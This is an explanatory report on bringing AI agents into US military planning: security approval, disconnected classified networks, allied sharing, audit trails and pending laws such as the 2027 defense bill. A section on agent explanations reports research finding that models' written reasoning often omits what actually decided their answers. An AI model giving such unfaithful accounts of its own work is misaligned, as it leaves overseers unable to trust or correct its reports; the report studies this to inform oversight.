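The analyst who noted changes at the Minab school in 2019 used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Headquarters have many gaps like this, and an agent can't close them by reading quickly. On an office network, an agent can be useful with only email, shared files and a calendar. But a campaign planner needs data on fuel stocks, target files and allied flight plans, which are often on separate networks with different owners. An official must accept the security risk before the agent can run on any of these networks.

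### Permission to run the software

An authorization to operate is the formal security approval that software needs before it may run on a military network. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from CSET, follows an imaginary program manager through the process:

1. Find an authorizing official, a senior government leader with the power to accept the risk for that kind of system.
2. Rate the sensitivity of the information the system will handle.
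3. Choose security requirements from a catalog of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military systems.
4. Put the protections in place and document them.
5. Have assessors inspect the system and its paperwork.
6. Wait for the official to approve the package or send it back.
7. Monitor the system afterward and report significant changes.

Security approval covers a combination of software, people and procedures for one mission, not the software alone. An agent approved to draft supply reports would therefore need another approval before a targeting cell could use it, even if nobody had changed its code. If the cell also fed it raw intelligence, the agent would usually need a further approval from the intelligence agencies, which work under separate authority.

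Newcomers can take months to find the right official, because no central directory lists the officials and what they cover. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different forms and expectations. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that bought Thunderforge, faced a queue of more than a year.

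Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no reliable figures on how long security approval usually takes. One cybersecurity firm reported timelines of up to 36 months across 20 projects, but a maximum is weak evidence of the typical time. The starting point also varies, since program managers count from the award of the contract and approving officials count from the day a complete package arrives.

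AI makes the security assessment harder. In Carroll's example, the assessor has never worked with AI and asks for documents that make no sense for the model. The approval also describes the software as it was when assessed, but AI companies keep releasing new versions. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of release. If a company released one every three months and approval took a year, a headquarters would stay about four versions behind.

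Approving officials are held responsible for security breaches but have had little to lose from delays. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed civilians had died while fixes for known software problems were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval. The quotation includes no checkable details, but delays could plausibly cause such harm because the faulty version stays in use until the fix is approved.

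### Networks that don't connect

An agent with security approval to run may still find little data. The fullest public account of this problem is *Defense Command and Control* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO interviewed officials at all 11 combatant commands for the report.

GAO found that analysts in operations centers read data from several screens and type them into another system, which it calls the "swivel chair" approach. They do this partly because the military restricts each level of classified data to certain networks. An agent on the secret network can't directly query an unclassified supply database, let alone a top-secret one.

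To move data between classification levels, a headquarters needs a cross-domain solution, a controlled link between networks with different security rules. Moving a file to a more secret network mainly risks bringing in malicious code, while moving one down risks disclosing secrets, so somebody has to check the contents. Someone must also have the authority to use the link. The military departments can classify data, but GAO found that this authority doesn't let them arrange transfers between levels. Officials blamed this limit for some of the longest delays in sharing data.

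Databases on the same network may still use incompatible formats. GAO blames contractors' proprietary designs and the services' habit of buying systems for their own needs. Intelligence agencies have their own data standards and often don't share their data with the wider department. A language model can translate between formats, but it can make mistakes. If one table lists jet fuel in gallons, another in pounds, and neither states the unit, confusing the two makes the stock figure wrong by a factor of almost seven.

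Access also depends on need to know, so an officer with a secret clearance may open a secret file only if the job requires it. Fortune (2026) quotes an interviewee, Harding, on the problem this creates for an AI model: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." The danger is greatest if developers train a model on the files, because someone with no right to see them might then extract their contents with a clever prompt. A safer design leaves the files where they are and lets the agent open only what its user may open. But then two officers who ask the same question can get different answers, and they may not realize that the agent couldn't see an important file.

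GAO published its report in April 2025, before Maven's largest expansion, so some of these gaps may have closed. However, GAO's web page for the report lists all three recommendations as open, without dating that status. One is for the defense secretary to identify and address the main obstacles to sharing data. The officials leading the effort had told the auditors that several of these obstacles were outside their authority.

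### What allies may see

Many US documents carry the label NOFORN, which bars all foreign nationals from seeing them. Officials told GAO that one secret database critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain had this label. An overly strict label can be difficult for staff to change later. Defense One reports that many countries missed a 2025 space exercise because the United States had based the exercise on an operational plan it couldn't release to foreign officials.

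US permission isn't always enough to share data among allies. If Australia and Japan each have a data-sharing agreement with the United States but not with each other, the staff can't put them on the same network. Eight allies make 28 pairs, and unless a single agreement covers everyone, one missing agreement can force the staff to set up another network.

The Pentagon shares classified information over many separate networks, according to the DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025). The Air Force is developing a common replacement that would attach access rules to each piece of data instead of relying on network boundaries. The inspector general found that this approach might not comply with existing policy on sharing with foreign partners. The department also had no standard for labeling the data on these networks, so software had no common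 labels to enforce.

### A plan that needs three sources

Suppose a planner on the US secret network asks an agent to schedule an attack on a missile depot for the following night. The agent has approval to run there, but it needs three items. The offices that can release them vary between headquarters, but the obstacles might look like this:

| Item | Where it is | Why the agent stops | Who can release it |
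|---|---|---|---|
| Table of guided bombs at the air base | Unclassified supply network | It has no approved link to that network | The supply staff and the office that controls transfers |
| Target file, marked NOFORN | Secret network | The planner isn't on the file's access list | The intelligence directorate |
| Flight plan of an allied tanker | Network shared with that ally | It has no account there, and the ally limits who may see the plan | The ally and the US office that runs the network |

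If the planner requests the bomb table, the flight plan and access to the target file at the same time, and these take two, three and four hours respectively, the agent has everything after four hours. It then drafts a schedule in a minute and proposes that the tanker arrive 40 minutes earlier.

The planner now has to tell the ally. But the schedule draws on a NOFORN file, so a foreign disclosure officer must first approve a version that gives the new refueling time and place without revealing the target. If approval takes six hours, the whole job takes 10. It would have taken 12 if a person had spent two hours writing the schedule, so the agent has saved a sixth of the time.

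Deciding in advance could save more time. If the headquarters had already agreed to release refueling times to this ally, the last step might take minutes. The agent would then finish in just over four hours, and the person in just over six.

The staff could avoid the transfer link by retyping the bomb table on the secret network. But the agent would then use a copy that nobody updates, and it could assign bombs that another squadron had dropped that morning.

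### NATO's fifteen months

NATO's purchase of Maven shows that there can be a delay between buying software and clearing it for full use. The alliance completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from its communications agency, NCIA. Resilience Media reported that Allied Command Operations expected full operational use to begin by late April, about 30 days later.

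Maven reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). That month NATO announced that its Security Accreditation Board had fully accredited the system on the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the program, said NATO could now use Maven for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities."

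Security review can't account for the whole 15 months. NATO staffs were already using Maven in the exercise Steadfast Duel 2025, which the Joint Warfare Centre called a crucial step toward full capability. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the program also added more than 50 applications during 2025. An official told Janes that, for technical reasons, NATO would not formally test Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise. Some of the time therefore went into building and connecting the system. The announcements don't include the date the accreditation board began its review, so the review's share of the delay is unknown.

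NATO can also use software to enforce national limits on shared data. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes how the program's AI chief, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, can tag an image that a country has supplied on condition that it not be used for targeting. The tag keeps the image out of Maven's targeting screens, so an officer can't use it there by mistake. This suits agents better than a rule that officers have to remember, but it still depends on someone applying the right tag.

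### Few models and scarce computers

A headquarters also needs a language model that can run on its classified network. The Pentagon had relied on Anthropic's Claude there and had no ready replacement when the two came into dispute. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their technology on secret and top-secret networks. According to DefenseScoop (2026), it was unclear which of them already had full authorization. Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks*, adds that even with these agreements there was no clear date for when the models would be available, and that military users had been slow to give up Anthropic's tools.

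Officials at several organizations had earlier told GAO of a similar worry, that the department would become locked into one contractor's AI software platform. A platform may be harder to replace than a model because a headquarters would also have to move its data and procedures.

Models also need secure computers, which Mazol, the senior research official, says are scarce. To address the shortage, the Pentagon has proposed AI Arsenal, which would pay for government-owned data centers run by contractors. Mazol also wants computers in priority theaters and in containers close to the fighting. Harper reported that Congress was still considering the request in September.

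Agents make the shortage worse because one task can require many calls to the model. Suppose 1,000 officers share computers that handle 50 calls at a time, and each call takes 30 seconds. That allows 6,000 calls an hour, enough for each officer to ask a chatbot six questions. If an agent needs 40 calls per task, the same computers can complete only 150 tasks an hour, or one task per officer every six or seven hours.

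The networks are in poor condition. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command, said in September 2026 that the military had postponed maintenance on them for three decades. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) quotes his warning that attackers can now use AI to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Updating old systems before connecting agents to them takes time, but without the updates, an intruder who got in through one of these flaws would be able to reach more.

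### Attempts to speed up approval and sharing

Under continuous authorization, an official approves a team's process for building and testing software, so the team can release updates without seeking a new approval for each one. Kessel Run, the Air Force software factory, began working this way in 2018, and the Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024. Carroll finds that this makes updates much faster but does little to speed up a first approval. Claims of approval "in a day" come from programs that had already built the necessary tools and relationships.

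Reciprocity means one office accepts another's security assessment. It often fails because officials differ on requirements and formats, can't easily open one another's files, and gain little by cooperating. Programs frequently give up and start a new package. The 2026 defense authorization act set deadlines for approvals, let programs appeal delays, and required officials to explain delays in writing. Carroll considers the act the only reform so far that changes officials' incentives, but it doesn't bind the intelligence agencies.

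The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants to make reciprocity "a foundational tenant" of a new process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. The plan builds on a framework from September 2025. Carroll thought the framework was too recent to judge, but she expected it to help ordinary cloud applications more than AI on drones or other field equipment.

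A developer can save more time by building on a platform that already has approval, because such platforms can meet more than 80% of the security requirements for software designed to run on them. Palantir's Foundry is one such platform, so the quickest way to get a new agent approved may also increase dependence on a single contractor, which worried people GAO interviewed.

Connecting databases has produced clearer results. In one Pentagon experiment, developers joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see supply problems with a proposed course of action. Previously, staff had combined documents and slides from operations and logistics planners. Some commands have adopted the change. Central Command told GAO that data sharing and processing methods from these experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. This is the command's own figure,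 but it supports the view that connecting data accounts for much of Maven's benefit. Pentagon officials told GAO they did not plan a single data repository for the whole department.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the department six months to begin the classification pilot announced in October 2026, so it has no results yet. It will use an Air Force system that could eventually hold the official record of every original classification decision. Hundreds of officials now make these decisions, and the Air Force says they often classify too much. Reducing overclassification could help agents more than faster transfers would, since a file with a lower marking may need no special release.

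Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that AI could also misclassify information faster than people do. An enemy might then obtain the information through an ally with weaker security, or piece together a secret from several individually harmless documents.

### What the barriers protect

Separate networks also limit the damage from an error or intrusion. An intruder who takes over an agent that can read only supply data sees nothing else. If the agent can also read target files and tanker schedules, the intruder may be able to work out where aircraft will be tomorrow night. Lubecke makes the related point that when a database relies on one outer wall for protection, anyone who gets past it can access everything inside.

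Stanton worries that an agent could do harm even without an intruder. He won't allow one on his network unless its operators understand what it is doing, because a change of settings could cut off the radio of a soldier under fire. He suggests testing such changes on a digital copy of the network first.

But a slow review can still be a poor one. Carroll argues that assessors who don't understand the software often complete checklists without finding the real risks. An Amazon Web Services employee told her that slow approvals can keep more secure versions of the company's services off classified networks. She would require a short list of critical protections and then have AI test each system continuously by attacking it. She still wants an assessment before first use, because a fine can't undo a leak of sensitive data.

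Some barriers loosened in 2026, though not always because of the war. In July the Pentagon halted a plan to require outside cybersecurity certification of contractors and kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The department has also added safeguards through a September instruction on AI-assisted software development. The instruction encourages the use of AI but requires a person to approve AI-written changes to functions critical to security or safety, and it bars staff from entering nonpublic code into unapproved AI tools (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

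| Barrier | Change in 2026 | Connection to the war |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Maven | Users doubled to more than 100,000 | Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury |
| Choice of models on classified networks | Agreements with eight companies | Followed the break with Anthropic |
| Outside certification of contractors | Halted; self-assessment continues | Unclear |
| Authorization to operate | Deadlines and appeals for delayed approvals | Congress acted before the war |
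| Use of AI to write software | Encouraged, with human approval of critical changes | Unclear |

Access to Maven has the clearest connection to the war. The risk depends on which files each account can access, but Mazol gave only the number of users. More users do not necessarily mean weaker need-to-know rules, because a new account might give access only to a shared map.

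## Audit trails and the rules that govern them

As more officers and agents gain access to Maven and similar systems, a headquarters needs a way to find out afterward how a decision was made. An audit trail records which data, software and people contributed to a decision, and when. Office software often keeps a simple version, such as a list of who opened a file. An agent's trail must be much fuller, because the agent may read 20 sources, call several programs and discard most of what it finds before an officer sees a recommendation.

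### What a usable record holds

Suppose an agent recommends one of several airfields as a base for tankers, and the choice turns out badly. An investigator would need these items:

| Part of the record | What to store | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every entry the agent read, with its source, date and version | The database overwrites the entry, and nobody can see the old figure |
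| Model | The exact version and its settings | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the error |
| Instructions | The officer's request, the agent's built-in instructions and its standing permissions | A badly worded request looks like a software error |
| Software called | Each query, its result, and any file the agent could not open | A missing source leaves no trace |
| Options rejected | Each option, with the score or rule that eliminated it | The shortlist looks like the full list |
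| Edits | The text before and after each human change | The software gets the blame for a person's change, or the reverse |
| Approval | Who approved, under what authority, when, and after how long | A rubber stamp looks the same as a careful review |
| Display | The screen as the approver saw it, including any warnings | A warning hidden in a menu looks like one the approver ignored |

The record has to include the agent's actual output, because running the model again may produce a different answer. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, just reordering the options often changed a model's answer. Each decision also needs one identifying number that every system uses. Otherwise an investigator has to match Maven's log with the fuel database's log by comparing times, which is difficult if the clocks differ by a few minutes. The agent also shouldn't be able to change or delete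 its own record.

Storage is a minor problem. If an agent calls a model 40 times per task and each call involves 40 kilobytes of text, a task takes up 1.6 megabytes. At 500 tasks a day, a one-terabyte drive would last more than three years. Drone video and satellite images are much larger, but the record can link to the original files, as long as those files are kept.

Classification is harder because a full record combines everything the agent read. The record normally needs the strictest marking of any source, and it would be very useful to a spy. If one file was NOFORN, an allied investigator can't read that part of the record, even if the mistake under investigation endangered an allied crew.

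### A wrong airfield, reconstructed twice

In a hypothetical case, a major asks an agent for the nearest airfield with 600,000 pounds of jet fuel, enough to fill three tankers. The agent recommends an airfield called West, and the major approves. The next day, the first tanker takes on only half a load before West runs out of fuel. The staff has to cancel the strikes that depended on the tankers.

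With a full record, the investigator first checks the data and finds that West's entry in the fuel database was "100,000," with no unit. The calculation log shows that the agent assumed gallons and multiplied by 6.7, the approximate weight in pounds of a gallon of fuel. That gave 670,000 pounds, enough to meet the request. But the database figure was already in pounds, so West had only a sixth of the fuel the tankers needed. The list of rejected options includes East, which had 900,000 pounds but was 40 minutes farther away.

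The investigator then looks at the human review. The saved screen shows "West: 670,000 lb, updated today," with no sign that the agent had converted anything. The major approved after 50 seconds without opening the source, but looking longer at the same screen would probably not have helped.

The model's version number reveals another cause, an update the headquarters had installed two days earlier. When the investigator runs the saved inputs ten times on each version, the old version flags the missing unit in nine runs and the new one in two. A search for the same conversion finds three other plans that rely on it, and the staff corrects them before anyone carries them out.

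Suppose the system stored only the final approval: the major's name, the time and the word "West." The database has replaced the old fuel figure, and the headquarters has updated the model again. The major remembers a screen that showed enough fuel but can't prove it. The investigator will probably conclude that the major failed to check the stock, and the headquarters may order more training. The missing unit stays in the database, and the other three plans go ahead. Yet this record would satisfy an auditor who asked only whether a person had approved the decision.

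### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

The investigator could also ask the agent why it chose West. The agent might answer that West was the nearest airfield with enough fuel. That would be a fair summary of its calculation, but it would leave out the cause of the error, which was the guess about the unit.

Researchers have found larger gaps between what models do and how they explain it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, in which you carry the one.

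In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models the same questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. These models are now old, and the questions were multiple choice, so the percentages may not apply to current planning agents. But the results show that a detailed and sensible explanation can omit what decided the answer.

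Joey Gagnard, a columnist, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* that military software must log why it chose one course of action over another, and that buyers should reject a vendor whose agent's reasoning is hard to audit. A log of the model's stated reasons is worth keeping because it suggests where to look, but an investigator should treat it much like a witness statement and check it against the data and the agent's calls to other software.

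A better test is to change one input and run the agent again, several times because its answers vary. If it picks East once the entry reads "100,000 pounds," the missing unit mattered, regardless of how the agent explains its choice. In this respect software is easier to investigate than a staff, because an officer can't be returned to an earlier state of mind with one fact changed. The test works only if the headquarters has kept the inputs and can still run the old model.

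### What is known about logging in practice

Very little is publicly known about what fielded planning systems record. Palantir's public documentation for Foundry, one of its commercial platforms, describes logs of user activity and a tool that traces data back to its sources. The documentation doesn't establish which records Central Command keeps in Maven, how long it keeps them, or whether they include what the approver saw on screen. In the Minab case, sources described software warnings about old intelligence, but it is not publicly known whether the system recorded who dismissed them.

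In the best-known statement about oversight, a defense intelligence security official told Defense One that governing every agent would be nearly impossible. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence about logging. But the worry is credible because the official was describing a department where many offices were starting to deploy agents at once.

Whether governing the agents is "nearly impossible" depends on what governing means. Reviewing each of the roughly 60,000 agents in Stanley's count for ten minutes a month would take 10,000 hours a month, or about 60 full-time staff, which the Pentagon could afford. Checking everything the agents do would take far more people, so a practical system would log all of it, review a sample, and look more closely at the few agents that can affect the use of force. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense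 One that the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call."

It is also unclear who would do this work. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable and follow the law. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum did not name an office to provide assurance or direct any money to it. The Pentagon's operational test office is an obvious candidate, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

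### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association says still lacks a clear definition. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

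The directive covers weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is closer to staff work because it includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them, both of which Maven does. But the definition covers these functions as parts of a weapon system, and Maven is a platform that sends orders to many weapons. A planning agent on a headquarters network is therefore probably outside the directive, even if it proposes every target in a campaign.

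The boundary is less clear when an agent passes an approved strike straight to a drone. An official could treat the agent and the drone as one system, or as two systems of which only the drone would need a review. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

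The text may be changing. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce a new version and told it to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum also called for "rigorous oversight," but Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) notes that it didn't specify what that would involve. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

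### The 2027 defense bill

Congress has considered extending the rules to planning software. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 draft, would give the defense secretary a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The updated policies would have to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The section names operational planning, target development and weaponeering, so the policies would almost certainly cover Thunderforge, Agent Network and Maven.

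In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" that planners had gone from using software to propose an attack on one target to asking it which targets to attack and with what. A conventional staff has built-in checks because many specialists work on the plan, but the reasons for an AI system's choice are almost impossible to understand.

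The word "intended" limits the section. In the earlier cargo example, the agent that delayed the small bombs wasn't intended to influence a strike, although it did. The Pentagon could decide that such an agent falls outside the rules. A test based on effects would cover it, but could also cover nearly every supply and personnel system in the department.

Section 1513 would require policies on "auditability, traceability, and accountability" without listing what a record must contain. It would not require the Pentagon to suspend any system while it writes the rules. Congress would get a progress report after 180 days, then reports twice a year through 2032 on which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended. Section 1512 would require a registry of the versions, performance and security status of AI on department-wide platforms. The registry would help the investigator in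 the airfield case, but it might not include an agent that a single headquarters had built for itself.

Senators have been more specific about records, though mostly for weapons:

| Text | Does it reach planning software? | Records required |
|---|---|---|
| House committee draft | Yes, by name | Left to the defense secretary |
| Senate committee bill | In part; it covers autonomous weapons and military AI | Target selection data and logic |
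| Kelly bill | In part; it covers any AI capability, but many duties refer to weapons | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Schiff bill | Only as part of a weapon system | The same, plus the accountable commander |

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would also set up a central collection of incident reports, modeled on similar collections in aviation. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. Such near misses could reveal a lot, because they are more common than disasters and people may be more willing to discuss them. But the bill's design requirements, including the one on records, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable." The Senate committee's bill contains substantial parts of Kelly's text, including the incident collection.

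Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. It would require these systems to inform operators, in real time or near real time, about the quality and sufficiency of their data. In the airfield case, a similar rule might have put the missing unit on the major's screen. However, neither Kelly's nor Schiff's requirement for records mentions what the approver saw or which options the software rejected. The term "decision logic" might cover the rejected options, but it could also mean only the model's own explanation.

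The bill's progress has been slow. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to start debate on its own (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's. A new text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally means that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on a version. That text was still a bill, and negotiators often change or drop provisions, so Section 1513 as drafted in May is evidence of what the House committee wanted and may not become law. If a one-year deadline became law in December 2026,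 the new policies would be due in December 2027.

The House committee's draft report also directs the Pentagon to evaluate Thunderforge by 1 March 2027, with input from every participating combatant command. The evaluation should cover Thunderforge's effect on the quality and speed of planning, its ability to find unexpected strategies, and a plan for expanding it. The committee doesn't ask how often the agents were wrong or whether anyone could reconstruct their advice. An evaluator could hardly judge quality without looking at errors, but the Pentagon could meet the request without publishing an error rate.

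### Allied rules and guidance on agent security

NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability." They cover military AI in general, so they apply to a planning agent. But they are short political commitments and don't specify what a log must contain. Britain's defense ministry has a more practical rulebook, JSP 936, whose first part dates from November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, not only to weapons, and requires senior officers to take responsibility for it. British and American staffs could therefore use similar planning software under quite different rules.

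US and allied cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents in April 2026. It advises organizations to start with low-risk tasks and to limit what each agent can access. The guidance is about security and doesn't bind a headquarters. Limiting access would also make investigations easier, because an investigator would have only one source to check if, for example, the agent could open only the fuel database.

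### Binding law, internal policy and delay

The main argument for a law is that the executive branch can change its own rules. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that the Pentagon's directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress. The board that Hegseth set up in January can waive internal testing requirements but not a statute. Congress has taken limited steps. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defense act includes a framework for assessing AI models and a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the 2027 act to go further.

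Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also argues that requirements affecting a system's design become harder to impose once a headquarters depends on it. The group wants vendors to document their tests and known failures before they win a contract. Setting requirements early makes sense for audit trails, since adding a log to software that never stored its rejected options may mean rebuilding part of it.

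The group's other main proposal is a law giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Five seconds may help someone stop a missile launch, but this precise rule would do nothing for a planner who has to check a target file. Officers in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, four times the proposed minimum, and their review still added little.

Internal policy can change faster than law as the technology changes. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed the instruction on AI-assisted software on 31 August, and it took effect eight days later, Harper reports. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but expects that it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. A law that specified today's log format could soon be out of date.

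Opponents of new rules argue that an enemy won't wait for them. Hegseth's January memo treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, and long waits for security approval show that safeguards can keep useful software from people who need it. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon had to remove many old barriers, but think it has neglected evaluation. They argue that operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has studied how it fails, so hurried fielding can also slow adoption.

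The objection about delay applies more strongly to extra approvals than to records, because another approver can add hours to every decision, while saving a screen takes less than a second. Congress could require that a record exist, list its minimum contents and decide which outside investigators may read it, leaving formats and technical details to the Pentagon. The House draft covers planning software and the Senate texts have more provisions on records, so combining them would cover more than either does alone.

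A full record could still discourage officers from overruling the agent, because it would show every time someone rejected its advice. Gagnard argues that if a headquarters punishes a commander who ignored the AI and then lost, others will follow the software blindly. Kelly's bill would let operators report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal, but it doesn't mention officers who overrule a recommendation and turn out to be wrong.
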